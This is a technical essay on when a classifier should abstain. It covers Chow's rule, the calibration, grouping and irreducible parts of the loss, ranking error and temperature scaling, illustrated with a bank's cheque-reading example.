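# Can a Separate Error Predictor Outperform a Model's Own Posterior?

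## When a classifier should abstain: Chow's rule and its conditions

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or scanned digits into the ten numerals. Most classifiers in use today assign a probability to every class and return the class with the highest one. One minus that probability is the classifier's estimate of its chance of being wrong. If a classifier assigns 0.9 to "7" and returns "7", its estimated chance of error is one in ten.

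Those figures are often inaccurate. Engineers can instead train a second model to distinguish cases the classifier got right from cases it got wrong. This error predictor estimates how likely the classifier is to be wrong on a given input. Engineers usually use it to decide when the classifier should abstain, that is, return no label and leave the input to somebody else. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the many ways to build systems that can abstain, a subject also called selective classification.

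Suppose a bank uses a machine to read cheques. For each digit, the machine either enters a numeral or passes the cheque to a clerk. A misread digit puts the wrong sum in somebody's account, but the clerk's time also costs money. A vendor offers a second program that uses the same scanned digit to predict whether the machine will misread it. Would those predictions be a better basis for choosing which cheques go to the clerk than the machine's own probabilities?

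The answer depends on which probabilities one means. The true posterior is the actual probability of each label given the input, under the distribution the inputs come from. For a handwritten digit, the true posterior of the label 7 is the share of digits with that appearance that their writers meant as a 7. The reported posterior is the model's estimate of the true posterior, given by the probabilities it outputs. Below, $\eta_y(x)$ is the true posterior of label $y$ on input $x$, $q_y(x)$ is the reported posterior, and $h(x)$ is the label the classifier returns.

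### The rule, one input at a time

In 1957, the engineer C. K. Chow derived the optimal rule for when a classifier should abstain, assuming the true posterior is known. Chow was working at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read characters from business documents such as cheques. Agrawala (1977) reprinted Chow's paper in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. The result is now called Chow's rule, and its modern derivation takes a few lines.

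Charge 1 for a wrong answer, nothing for a right one, and a fixed amount $c$ for abstaining. Consider a single input $x$. Returning label $y$ costs $1-\eta_y(x)$ on average, since that is the chance of being wrong. The cheapest label to return is the most probable one, at a cost of $1-\max_y \eta_y(x)$. Abstaining costs $c$ whatever the input. So the classifier should answer when

$$\max_y \eta_y(x) > 1-c$$

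and abstain when the largest posterior falls below $1-c$. At exact equality both choices cost the same. Nothing more is needed for the whole stream of inputs, because the total expected cost is an average over inputs and the choice on one input places no constraint on the choice on any other.

With $c = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.75. Suppose the bank's digits come in three kinds and the reader always returns the most probable label.

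| Kind of digit | Share of all digits | Largest true posterior | Expected cost of answering | Cost of abstaining | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.25 | Answer |
| Smudged | 15% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Abstain |
| Barely legible | 5% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 | Abstain |

A reader that always answers has an average loss of 0.091 per digit. Chow's rule lowers this to 0.066, of which 0.016 comes from errors on clear digits and 0.05 from passing the other digits to the clerk. Most of the reduction comes from the barely legible digits, although there are only a third as many of them as smudged ones, because abstaining on a smudged digit reduces the loss by only 0.05.

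The vendor's program cannot get below 0.066. Write $r(x) = 1-\max_y \eta_y(x)$ for the error probability of the best answer, and let $a(x)$ be the probability with which some rival rule answers on input $x$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a(X)\,r(X) + (1-a(X))\,c\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{r(X),\,c\}\big],$$

and Chow's rule attains the right-hand side. The inequality holds for every function $a$ of the input, including one that a very large network computes after training on millions of past mistakes. Three in ten of the smudged digits will come out wrong if the reader answers. To do better, the vendor's program would have to pick those three out from the other seven, and the true posterior is by definition the uncertainty that remains once the whole scan is known. The inequality also gives the price of a bad decision. A rule that answers where it should abstain, or the reverse, pays $|r(x)-c|$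 more than it had to on that input.

Chow's 1957 version was more general than this and described a physical machine. A magnetised character passes a read head, a tapped delay line samples the voltage, and the machine computes how probable those voltages are under each possible character. The designer sets a separate weight for every kind of misreading, rejection and correct reading, because registering a four as an asterisk may do less harm than registering it as a nine. The optimal machine computes a weighted sum for each possible decision, including rejection, and chooses the decision with the lowest sum. For designers who prefer not to assign these weights, Chow also derived the rule with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. It accepts the most probable character if that character's share of the total probability exceeds a constant $\beta$, which the designer adjusts until the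 rejection rate reaches the most the bank can tolerate. This share is the true posterior, and $\beta$ corresponds to $1-c$.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows that, under the optimal rule, one can compute the error rate from the rejection rates alone. If the threshold is tightened slightly, the machine rejects a few more inputs, all with error probability close to some value $t$. A share $t$ of them would have been errors, so each additional rejection removes $t$ errors on average. In the bank's case, each rejection removes an average of 0.6 errors for the barely legible digits and 0.3 for the smudged ones. Adding up these reductions as the threshold changes gives the error rate without any need to check labels.

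So even the best rule rejects correct readings, since the reader would have got seven in ten of the smudged digits right. Similar inefficiency appears in practice. More than twenty-five organisations submitted digit readings with confidence scores to the First Census OCR Systems Conference, a comparison of character-reading systems. Geist and Wilkinson fitted one three-parameter function to the resulting curves of error against rejection, for rejection rates up to 15%, and showed that it corresponds to an inherently inefficient rejection process. Poor confidence scores could produce such a curve, but so could digits that are ambiguous to any reader, and the curve alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

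### A classifier that does not return the best label

The bank's reader has so far always returned the most probable label, but real classifiers sometimes don't. In much of continental Europe, people write a 1 with a long upstroke, which makes it look like a 7. Suppose that for scans of this shape the true posterior is 0.8 for "1" and 0.2 for "7", but the reader returns "7". A rule that used only the largest true posterior would accept this answer, because 0.8 is above the threshold of 0.75, even though the answer is wrong 80% of the time.

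What matters for a fixed classifier is its correctness probability, the true probability, given the input, that this particular model's answer is right:

$$\kappa(x) = \eta_{h(x)}(x).$$

The same derivation works with $\kappa(x)$ in place of the largest posterior. Answering has expected loss $1-\kappa(x)$, abstaining has loss $c$, and the best rule answers when $\kappa(x) > 1-c$. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, states the result for a fixed model and any loss function, and proves it the same way, by minimising at each input separately. Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, proved that the best rule is still a threshold on $\kappa(x)$ when the designer fixes a target error rate instead of a loss for abstaining, and that this holds for any classifier, however poor. Borges, Pacheco and Silva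 point out in *Soft Dice Confidence* (2024) that the familiar version with the largest posterior is the special case of a classifier that picks the most probable label. $\kappa(x)$ equals $\max_y\eta_y(x)$ only in that case.

For a fixed classifier and a fixed cost $c$, no rule that reads only $x$, including an error predictor, has an expected cost below $\mathbb{E}[\min\{1-\kappa(X),\,c\}]$. An error predictor can reach this bound. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) analysed the most direct way of training one, which is to regress the classifier's observed loss on the input by least squares. With unlimited data and a function class that contains the classifier's expected loss at each input, the regression returns exactly that function, which is $1-\kappa(x)$ under 0-1 loss. More training brings the predictor closer to this function but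 cannot improve on it.

Knowing $\kappa$ is less useful than knowing the true posterior, though. On the continental 1, an error predictor that correctly outputs 0.2 sends the cheque to the clerk at a cost of 0.25. Someone who knew the true posterior would change the answer to "1", at an expected cost of 0.20. A low $\kappa$ is enough to find the likelier label when there are only two classes, but with ten classes it leaves nine candidates.

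The bank has $q$ but not $\kappa$ or $\eta$, so the obvious approach is to use $q$ as if it were true and answer when $\max_y q_y(x) > 1-c$. This is the plug-in rule. Neural networks usually produce their probabilities with a softmax, a function that turns the network's final scores into positive numbers summing to one, so the literature also calls the plug-in score the maximum softmax probability. Chow's optimality proof covers the plug-in rule only if $q$ equals $\eta$. Fukunaga and Kessell reported a problem with using estimates in place of the true distributions as early as 1972. They used Chow's link between rejections and errors to estimate error rates from unlabelled samples, and found that the method underestimated the error when the parameters of the distributions were themselves estimates.

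### How much of the posterior a rule needs

The plug-in rule can still make the right decision despite considerable error in $q$, because it needs only the most probable label and whether that label's probability exceeds the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-class example. At $c = 0.2$, once the positive class is known to have a probability above 0.8, learning whether it also exceeds 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't change the decision.

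They build a method on this by training a yes-or-no classifier for each class. The training loss penalises false positives and false negatives unequally, with the weights set so that the ideal classifier outputs yes exactly when that class has a probability above $1-c$. Since $c$ is below 0.5 in their setting, at most one class can pass, and if none does, the system abstains. They avoid estimating probabilities because of the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's maxim that, with limited data, one should not solve a harder general problem as a step towards solving an easier specific one. Such a system can therefore follow Chow's rule even with training losses that don't yield probabilities, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines.

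Many errors in a reported posterior are therefore harmless to the bank. If the reader reports 0.9999 on clear digits where 0.98 is right, the plug-in rule at $c=0.25$ still makes the correct decision, and an error predictor that corrects the number saves the bank nothing. Small errors can change the decision only near the threshold, where a wrong decision adds little expected loss because $|r(x)-c|$ is small. The added loss is large when $r(x)$ is far from $c$ and the reported posterior falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

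Often nobody can name $c$, which in the bank's case means saying how many minutes of a clerk's time equal one misplaced payment. Designers can instead use coverage, the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Chow's rule gives the bank a coverage of 0.80 and a selective risk of 0.02. They can fix coverage and minimize selective risk, or fix selective risk and maximize coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same solution as the cost version, which is to rank inputs by the classifier's expected loss and answer those below a cut-off.

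To see why, suppose a rule answers some inputs with a correctness probability of 0.6 and abstains on equally many with 0.8. Swapping the two groups keeps coverage the same and reduces errors. An optimal rule leaves no such swap to make, so it answers inputs in descending order of correctness probability. When inputs tie, the rule sometimes has to choose among them at random. If the bank wants a 5% error rate among answered digits, the reader should answer all the clear ones and a random 64% of the smudged ones, which are all alike, for a coverage of just under 0.90.

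Under this formulation, only the ordering of inputs matters. Franc and colleagues call any score that ranks inputs in the same order as the expected loss a proper uncertainty score, and show that it can replace the expected loss if the cut-off is adjusted to match. The score can therefore be in arbitrary units, and even a reported posterior that is far too high everywhere will work, provided it still ranks the inputs correctly.

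Researchers who compare scores without committing to a threshold commonly use the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking by correctness probability gives the highest AUROC that any function of the input can have, because for two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the probability that $x$ is right and $x'$ wrong exceeds the probability of the reverse by $\kappa(x)-\kappa(x')$. That maximum is usually below 1. For the bank's digits it is about 0.86, with ties counted as half. A vendor who reports 0.86 on these digits therefore can't do better, but the same score might be poor on digits that are all perfectly legible to a human. Interpreting an AUROC requires some idea of how ambiguous the inputs are, which is usually unknown.

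### What has to hold for the bound to bind

The inequality behind Chow's rule is arithmetic, but it applies to a given error predictor only under four assumptions: both models receive the same information, inputs keep coming from the same distribution, the costs are the ones in the formula, and the true posterior is known. Each assumption fails in some applications, and each failure makes a different kind of gain possible.

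The clearest case is a second program that has information the reader lacks. A cheque also carries the amount in words, which the second program might read. Suppose this splits the smudged digits into two halves, one where the reader's answer agrees with the words and is right with probability 0.99, and one where it disagrees and is right with probability 0.41. The average is still 0.70, so the reader's posterior was correct given the digit alone. But the bank can now accept the first half at a cost of 0.01 and send the second to the clerk at 0.25, which lowers the average cost from 0.25 to 0.13. Extra information can never raise the minimum cost, and it lowers it only when it moves some inputs across the threshold. The extra information can also come from the scan itself. If a classifier reduces the scan to a few features and reports a perfect posterior given those features, a second model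 that reads the full scan may still improve on it. The bank could also give the amount in words, or the full scan, to the reader itself.

The true posterior depends on the data distribution, which can change. If the bank merges with a continental one, a scan that used to be a 7 is now more often a 1. A reported posterior that was exactly right before the merger is then wrong, and an error predictor trained on mistakes made since the merger can improve on it because its data is newer. Hendrickx and colleagues also distinguish abstaining on ambiguous inputs, which is Chow's subject, from abstaining on inputs unlike anything in the training set, where a classifier's probabilities may be based on little evidence.

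The largest posterior is the right score only if all errors are equally bad. Otherwise, the score should be the expected loss $\sum_y \eta_y(x)\,\ell(y,h(x))$, where $\ell(y,h(x))$ is the loss from returning $h(x)$ when the truth is $y$. An error predictor trained on money lost will beat a threshold on the largest posterior whenever a digit that is probably right would be ruinous if wrong. It wins because the threshold uses the wrong score, and anyone who knew the true posterior and the loss for each error could match it by computing the expected loss directly.

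The remaining assumption, that the true posterior is known, almost never holds. Suppose the digit reader assigns a probability of 0.90 to its answers on the smudged digits, when the correct value is 0.70. The plug-in rule now answers them instead of abstaining, and the average loss rises from 0.066 to 0.0735. An error predictor that sees the same scans can remove this 0.0075 increase if it has learned from past mistakes that the reader gets 30% of these digits wrong. It brings the loss closer to Chow's bound, which still applies because the predictor has no information about each digit beyond the scan. Any error predictor on the same input can reduce the loss by at most the difference between the plug-in rule's loss and that bound.

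Fumera and colleagues showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and reported better results with this method on multisensor remote-sensing images. Class thresholds are about the smallest correction one could add to a classifier, since they use only the reported posterior and the predicted label. They can correct a digit classifier that is overconfident about sevens and underconfident about ones, but they can't separate easy sevens from hard ones that have the same reported posterior. Whether a learned error predictor has much to gain therefore depends on whether the reported posterior is miscalibrated, meaning that the share of right answers among inputs given confidence $t$ differs from $t$, or has grouping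 loss, meaning that inputs with the same reported posterior differ in their true probabilities.

### When the clerk makes mistakes too

Chow's rule charges a flat $c$ for abstaining, as if the clerk were infallible. Suppose instead that consulting the clerk costs $c_0$ and that the clerk misreads input $x$ with probability $e(x)$. Those errors land in customers' accounts like any others, so the reader should answer when

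$$1-\kappa(x) < c_0 + e(x).$$

The threshold is no longer fixed. Suppose $c_0$ is 0.05. If the clerk misreads 28% of the smudged digits, deferring has an expected loss of 0.33, against 0.30 for answering, so the reader should answer. If the clerk misreads only 10% of the barely legible digits, perhaps by looking at the rest of the cheque, deferring has an expected loss of 0.15, against 0.60 for answering. An error predictor that estimated $\kappa$ perfectly would not be enough to decide when to defer, because the decision also depends on the clerk's error rate.

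Soen considers the case where the second reader is the best possible model and the loss is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the true label. A fixed model's expected log-loss on an input is the sum of the entropy of the true posterior, which measures how ambiguous the input is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and reported posteriors, which measures how far off the model's probabilities are. If abstaining incurs a fixed loss $c$, the best rule is to abstain when this sum reaches $c$. If abstaining means passing the input to the ideal model, that model's expected loss, which is the entropy, is added to $c$. The entropy then cancels, and the best rule is to defer when the divergence alone reaches $c$. An ambiguous digit is therefore not deferred if the model correctly gives two labels a probability of one half each, while a digit the model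 labels correctly can be deferred if its probabilities are confident but wrong.

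## How a reported posterior can be wrong: calibration, grouping and ranking

Suppose the bank's reader reports a confidence of 0.8 for each digit in a batch, and 80% of its answers are right. An engineer who checked only the accuracy over the whole batch would find nothing wrong. But half of the digits may come from careful writers, where the reader is right 95% of the time, and half from hurried writers, where it is right 65% of the time. The reported posterior is then too low for every digit in the first group and too high for every digit in the second. A second program that could recognise hurried handwriting could improve on these confidences, even though it reads the same scans.

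### Three parts of the expected loss

Write $s(x)=\max_y q_y(x)$ for the reader's confidence, and let $Z$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect confidence would equal the correctness probability $\kappa(x)$ on every input. The squared error $(s(x)-Z)^2$ is a natural way to score it, because its average is lowest when $s(x)=\kappa(x)$. Let $m(s)$ be the share of right answers among inputs with confidence $s$, which statisticians call the calibration curve. The average squared error then splits into three parts:

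$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s-Z)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(s-m(s))^2\big]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\kappa(X)-m(s))^2\big]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(X)(1-\kappa(X))\big]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

The cross terms vanish because $Z$ averages to $\kappa(x)$ at any given input and $\kappa(x)$ averages to $m(s)$ among inputs with the same confidence, so the split is exact.

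Calibration loss is the squared difference between the confidence and the share of right answers. Grouping loss is the variance of the correctness probability among inputs that receive the same confidence. Irreducible loss is the randomness that remains once the whole input is known. The three parts for the bank's batch are as follows.

| Part | Value on the batch | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
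| Calibration loss | 0 | Remapping the confidence |
| Grouping loss | 0.0225 | A model that reads more than the confidence |
| Irreducible loss | 0.1375 | Information that is not in the scan |
| Total | 0.16 | |

A one-dimensional correction that replaces each confidence $s$ with $m(s)$ removes calibration loss, and an engineer can estimate that curve from a modest number of labelled examples. No function of $s$ alone can reduce grouping loss, because it gives the same output for a carefully written digit and a hurried one that both received 0.8. To reduce it, a second model needs other inputs, such as the scan, the reader's internal features or the probabilities of the other nine numerals.

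Irreducible loss falls only with new information. For the smudged digits, the amount written in words provided that information and split a correctness probability of 0.70 into 0.99 and 0.41. The irreducible loss was 0.21 given the digit alone and is about 0.126 given the words as well. The difference has become grouping loss that a second model can remove.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, credit the decomposition to Kull and Flach (2015). It holds for any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a loss whose average is lowest only when the reported probabilities are the true ones. Log-loss is another such rule. Under it, the divergence between true and reported posteriors, which Soen used for deferral, splits on average into a calibration part and a grouping part. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also collected passages from the literature that treat a calibrated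 classifier's output as the true posterior. The bank's batch is a counterexample, and so is a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day.

### What the split is worth to the bank

With an abstention cost of $c=0.25$, the reader should answer when its probability of being correct exceeds 0.75. The reported posterior of 0.8 exceeds this threshold, so the reader answers the whole batch, at an average cost of 0.20. With a predictor that distinguishes the two halves, the reader answers the careful digits at a cost of 0.05 and sends the hurried ones to the clerk at 0.25. The average cost is then 0.15, the lowest Chow's rule allows on this batch.

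A real predictor would confuse some of the digits. If it recognises each kind four times in five, the reader is right on 71% of the digits it flags as hurried, so the bank sends those to the clerk. The reader is right on 89% of the rest, and the average cost is 0.18. If the predictor recognises each kind only three times in five, the reader is right on 77% of the flagged digits, which is still above the threshold. The bank should then answer all of them and saves nothing, even though the predictor carries information about errors. On this batch, the predictor lowers the average cost only if it is right more than two times in three.

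*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives how much utility is lost to each kind of error in yes-or-no decisions where each combination of decision and outcome has its own utility. Choosing whether to answer or abstain is one such decision, with a threshold of $t = 1-c$ on the probability of correctness. The paper proves that the best rule using only the score is to recalibrate it and apply the usual threshold. Such a rule must make the same decision for all inputs with the same score, and their average correctness, $m(s)$, determines which decision has the higher expected utility. A better recalibration method can therefore help only by estimating $m(s)$ more accurately.

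They call the extra cost relative to a better decision regret. The regret from miscalibration at score $s$ is

$$R_{\text{cal}}(s)=\begin{cases}|m(s)-t| & \text{if } s \text{ and } m(s) \text{ fall on opposite sides of } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the reader had reported 0.7 on the batch instead of 0.8, it would have abstained on every digit, for an average penalty of 0.25. Recalibrating to 0.8 would reduce the penalty to 0.20, and also distinguishing the two kinds of handwriting would reduce it to 0.15. Miscalibration accounts for half of the 0.10 excess penalty, as the formula gives $|0.8-0.75|=0.05$, and grouping accounts for the other half. If the reader had reported 0.99, its calibration loss would have been larger than with 0.7, but recalibration would not have reduced the penalty, because 0.99 and 0.8 lead to the same decision.

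The engineer could also leave the score alone and move the threshold. If the calibration curve never falls as the score rises, some threshold on the raw score removes all the regret caused by miscalibration. Finding that threshold takes no less work than recalibrating the score, because both require an estimate of the same curve.

Grouping loss has no such exact formula, because the same variance can be harmless or costly depending on where the correctness probabilities lie. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore bounded the regret from both sides. Let $G(s)$ be the variance of $\kappa$ among inputs with score $s$. The regret that remains after recalibration is at least

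$$\max\{0,\;G(s)-V(s)\},\qquad V(s)=\begin{cases}(1-m(s))\,(m(s)-t) & \text{if } m(s)\ge t\\ m(s)\,(t-m(s)) & \text{if } m(s)<t.\end{cases}$$

$V(s)$ is the largest variance that can exist without any input being on the wrong side of the threshold. With an average of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.75, the most spread-out harmless arrangement has a fifth of the digits read with certainty and the rest read correctly 75% of the time. Its variance is 0.01. The bank's batch has a variance of 0.0225, so some of its digits must be below the threshold, and the regret is at least 0.0125. The upper bound,

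$$\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{G(s)+(m(s)-t)^2}-|m(s)-t|\Big),$$

comes to about 0.054. The true figure of 0.05 is close to it.

If the penalty for abstaining were 0.5, the threshold would be 0.5 and both kinds of digit would be above it. The grouping loss would still be 0.0225, but a perfect error predictor would not improve any decisions. Grouping loss matters most where the recalibrated confidence is close to the threshold. Exactly at the threshold, any grouping loss produces regret. Miscalibration matters most where $m(s)$ is far from the threshold and the reported score is on the other side of it.

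### Estimating what recalibration leaves behind

The bank can measure $m(s)$ by counting right answers. Measuring $G(s)$ is harder, because each digit has only one outcome and its correctness probability is never observed. Before 2022 nobody had a general estimator for grouping loss. The one in *Beyond Calibration* divides the inputs with a given confidence into regions by their features and computes the share of right answers in each region. If the share is 60% in one region and 80% in another, the inputs can't all have had a correctness probability of 70%.

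The variance between the regions is a lower bound on the grouping loss because it leaves out the variance inside each region. If regions sorted the bank's digits by handwriting correctly four times in five, their averages would be 0.89 and 0.71, and the estimate would be 0.0081, while the true grouping loss is 0.0225. Regions unrelated to handwriting would give an estimate of zero, so a low estimate does not prove that a second model cannot improve on the posterior.

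Perez-Lebel and colleagues make two corrections to avoid overestimating grouping loss. Measured correctness differs by chance between regions with few labels, so they subtract the difference they would expect from chance alone. The second correction is for binning. Because confidence is continuous, they have to pool nearby values into bins to get enough examples. Inputs in a bin from 0.75 to 0.85 differ in average correctness simply because their confidence differs. Recalibration could have handled that variation, so they subtract it too. With both corrections, they found grouping loss in pre-trained vision and language networks, most notably when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

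The 2025 paper used this estimator to predict when recalibration would be enough. The task was detecting hate speech, with six pre-trained language classifiers, 14 datasets and 11 decision thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. For each combination, Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated the regret from miscalibration and from grouping, then applied nine corrections and recorded how much each improved the decisions. Five of the nine only remapped the score. The other four also used the classifier's internal features. One retrained the classifier's last layer, and two trained random forests or boosted trees on the features together with the reported probability. The fourth, which needs little computation, replaced each score with the share of positives in its bin and region. This method is a simple form of multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups as well as on average.

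The estimated regret from miscalibration predicted the benefit of recalibration well. The squared correlation was 0.88 for isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from score to outcome. Four standard measures of calibration error predicted the benefit very poorly. This is expected from the regret formula, since those measures count every discrepancy between confidence and accuracy, including the many that change no decision.

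Isotonic regression was also the best of the five remapping methods and at least ten times faster than the others. More elaborate recalibration did not improve on it, but retraining the last layer and using tree models did. The estimated grouping regret had a squared correlation of about 0.5 with these further gains, against 0.1 or less for calibration error, the AUROC and the average squared error. The sum of the grouping and miscalibration regrets predicted the whole gain from retraining the last layer with a squared correlation of 0.83. Miscalibration regret alone reached 0.6, so much of the variation between cases came from faults that a one-dimensional correction could fix. The extra gain from boosted trees took about ten million times the computation of isotonic regression.

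An engineer could therefore run isotonic regression first, estimate the grouping regret, and train a second model only if the estimate is large enough to justify it. However, some of the classifiers were trained on different data from the datasets they were tested on, while the second models were trained on labels from those datasets. Part of the second models' advantage may come from newer data, as with the merged banks, and would shrink if the original classifier had been trained on the same distribution.

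### Ranking error

A bank that names $c$ needs confidences that fall on the correct side of a fixed threshold. A bank that instead decides to have the machine answer, say, two thirds of its digits needs only the right order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure the cost of a wrong order. At coverage $\gamma$, let $A_\gamma$ be the inputs with the highest scores and $A^*_\gamma$ an equally large set with the highest correctness probabilities. The ranking error is

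$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(X)\mid X\in A^*_\gamma\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(X)\mid X\in A_\gamma\big],$$

the accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong inputs.

The bank's batch could also include a third kind of digit, as common as each of the other two, on which the reader reports 0.85 and is right 85% of the time. The reported posterior would still be perfectly calibrated. At a coverage of one third, though, the reader would accept only the new digits, with an accuracy of 0.85. Accepting the careful digits instead would give 0.95, so the ranking error is 0.10. At a coverage of two thirds, the reader would accept the new digits and a random half of the others, with an accuracy of 0.825 when 0.90 was possible.

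Any strictly increasing correction to the confidence keeps the digits in the same order, so at every coverage the machine accepts the same digits and makes the same errors. Even if the correction greatly improves calibration, it leaves ranking error unchanged. It can save money only at a fixed $c$, by moving all the digits in some range of confidence across 0.75.

A recalibration map is certain to preserve the ranking of inputs only if it is strictly increasing. Rabanser and Papernot at first list isotonic regression and histogram binning among the methods that preserve order, but both can map different scores to the same value. Isotonic regression has flat steps, and histogram binning replaces all the scores in an interval with a single number. Inputs that had an order then become ties, and the machine has to choose among them at random. They later advise against histogram binning for this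 reason, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which histogram binning and methods that adjust each class separately consistently lowered the AUROC.

Ranking error can also arise without grouping loss. If a reader reports 0.9 on digits it gets right 60% of the time and 0.8 on digits it gets right 70% of the time, its accuracy falls as its confidence rises. Replacing each confidence $s$ with $m(s)$ fixes the order, because $m$ decreases between these two values. Once the confidence is calibrated, any remaining ranking error must come from grouping loss.

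Rabanser and Papernot compare a classifier with an ideal that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. They bound the shortfall by the sum of label noise, approximation error (how far the classifier is from the best possible labels), ranking error and a term for finite samples. Their formula for approximation error doesn't match its description. It compares the probability that the returned label is right with the probability that the true label is 1, so with two classes it is zero whenever the classifier returns 1, even if 1 is the less likely label. For example, if the true probability of 1 is 0.3 on every input and the classifier always returns 1, the shortfall at a coverage of 0.3 is 0.7, but the terms of the bound sum to only 0.3 even with unlimited data. Using the gap between the best label's probability and the returned label's probability instead adds the missing 0.4. The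 mistake in the approximation term does not affect the ranking term.

### Why temperature scaling can change the order

The most common correction for neural networks is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017. It divides all the network's final scores, called logits, by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax, so the returned label never changes. A $T$ above 1 makes the network less confident, and the engineer chooses the value that best fits held-out data.

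The usual measure of how well temperature scaling works is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reprints the original results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For a 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26% by fitting a single parameter.

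In terms of the reported probabilities, the new confidence is

$$s_T(x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq h(x)}\big(q_j(x)/q_{h(x)}(x)\big)^{1/T}}.$$

With two classes, the sum has one term, which the confidence alone determines. The correction is then strictly increasing, so the order stays the same. With more classes, the new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. Suppose the reader labels two digits "7" with confidence 0.8. For the first, the remaining 0.2 all goes to "1", and for the second, it is divided evenly among the nine other numerals. At $T=2$, the first digit's confidence becomes 0.67 and the second's becomes 0.40, whereas any function of the original confidence alone would give both the same value.

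Temperature scaling can also change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At $T=1$ their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512. At $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks higher. Whether this helps depends on which of the two the network is more likely to get right. Engineers usually choose $T$ to improve the probabilities, so any improvement in ranking is a side effect.

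The number of such reversals depends on how many pairs of inputs cross in confidence between a temperature of 1 and the chosen temperature, which has to be found by experiment. Rabanser and Papernot expect reversals to be rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the order can stay reversed after the confidences cross. In their example, the confidences are equal at a temperature of about 1.72, and the order is reversed at every higher temperature.

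Galil and colleagues studied networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that choosing the temperature in the standard way, to maximise the likelihood of held-out labels, improved selective classification for some networks and worsened it for others. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023), which cites this result, proposes choosing the temperature that minimises the area under the curve of error rate against coverage. This directly targets how predictions are ranked by confidence.

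Cattelan and Silva found another adjustment that worked well across 84 ImageNet networks. They centred each input's logits, divided them by a measure of their overall size, and used the largest result as the confidence. This reduced the area, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect order and 1 a random one, by up to 62%, and tuning needed at most one labelled example per class. EfficientNet-V2-XL, for example, is accurate but has unusually poor confidence scores. Before tuning, its error rate did not fall below 5% however many inputs it rejected. Afterwards, it reached 2% while still answering 55.3% of inputs. These gains are consistent with the limit on rules that use only the score, because this adjustment and temperature scaling both use the full set of logits. An error predictor that beats the raw softmax confidence on such a network may therefore do no better than a one-parameter adjustment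 of the logits, so experiments that compare it only with the raw confidence can overstate its value.

### Calibration and ordering on the same networks

Rabanser and Papernot compared calibration with ordering on CIFAR-100, using a small convolutional network and two larger ones, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50. They tested each network's softmax confidence before and after temperature scaling. They also tested self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training, and an ensemble, which averages the predictions of five networks trained from different starting points. They measured ordering by how far accuracy fell below that of an ideal ranking, which accepts all correct answers before any wrong ones, averaged over all coverage levels.

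Temperature scaling improved calibration on all three networks but left the shortfall almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training reduced the shortfall slightly, and the ensembles reduced it most. The same pattern held on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, and on StanfordCars, which has 196 classes of car photographs. In a smaller test on the language model Gemma 3, calibration also improved while the ordering did not, and an ensemble improved both.

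The temperature result is better controlled because only the confidence changes, while the network and its answers stay fixed. An ensemble is a different classifier that gives different answers. Cattelan and Silva left ensembles out of their study, partly because earlier work suggested that ensembles help by being better predictors in general, not through any special ability to represent uncertainty. Ensembles also take several times the computation for every input. Their success therefore doesn't show that a second model could improve the order of a fixed network's answers by as much. Some of the shortfall also can't be recovered, because it is measured against an ideal that requires knowing which answers on ambiguous digits will turn out right.

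## Why beating the model's own loss estimate reveals a multicalibration failure

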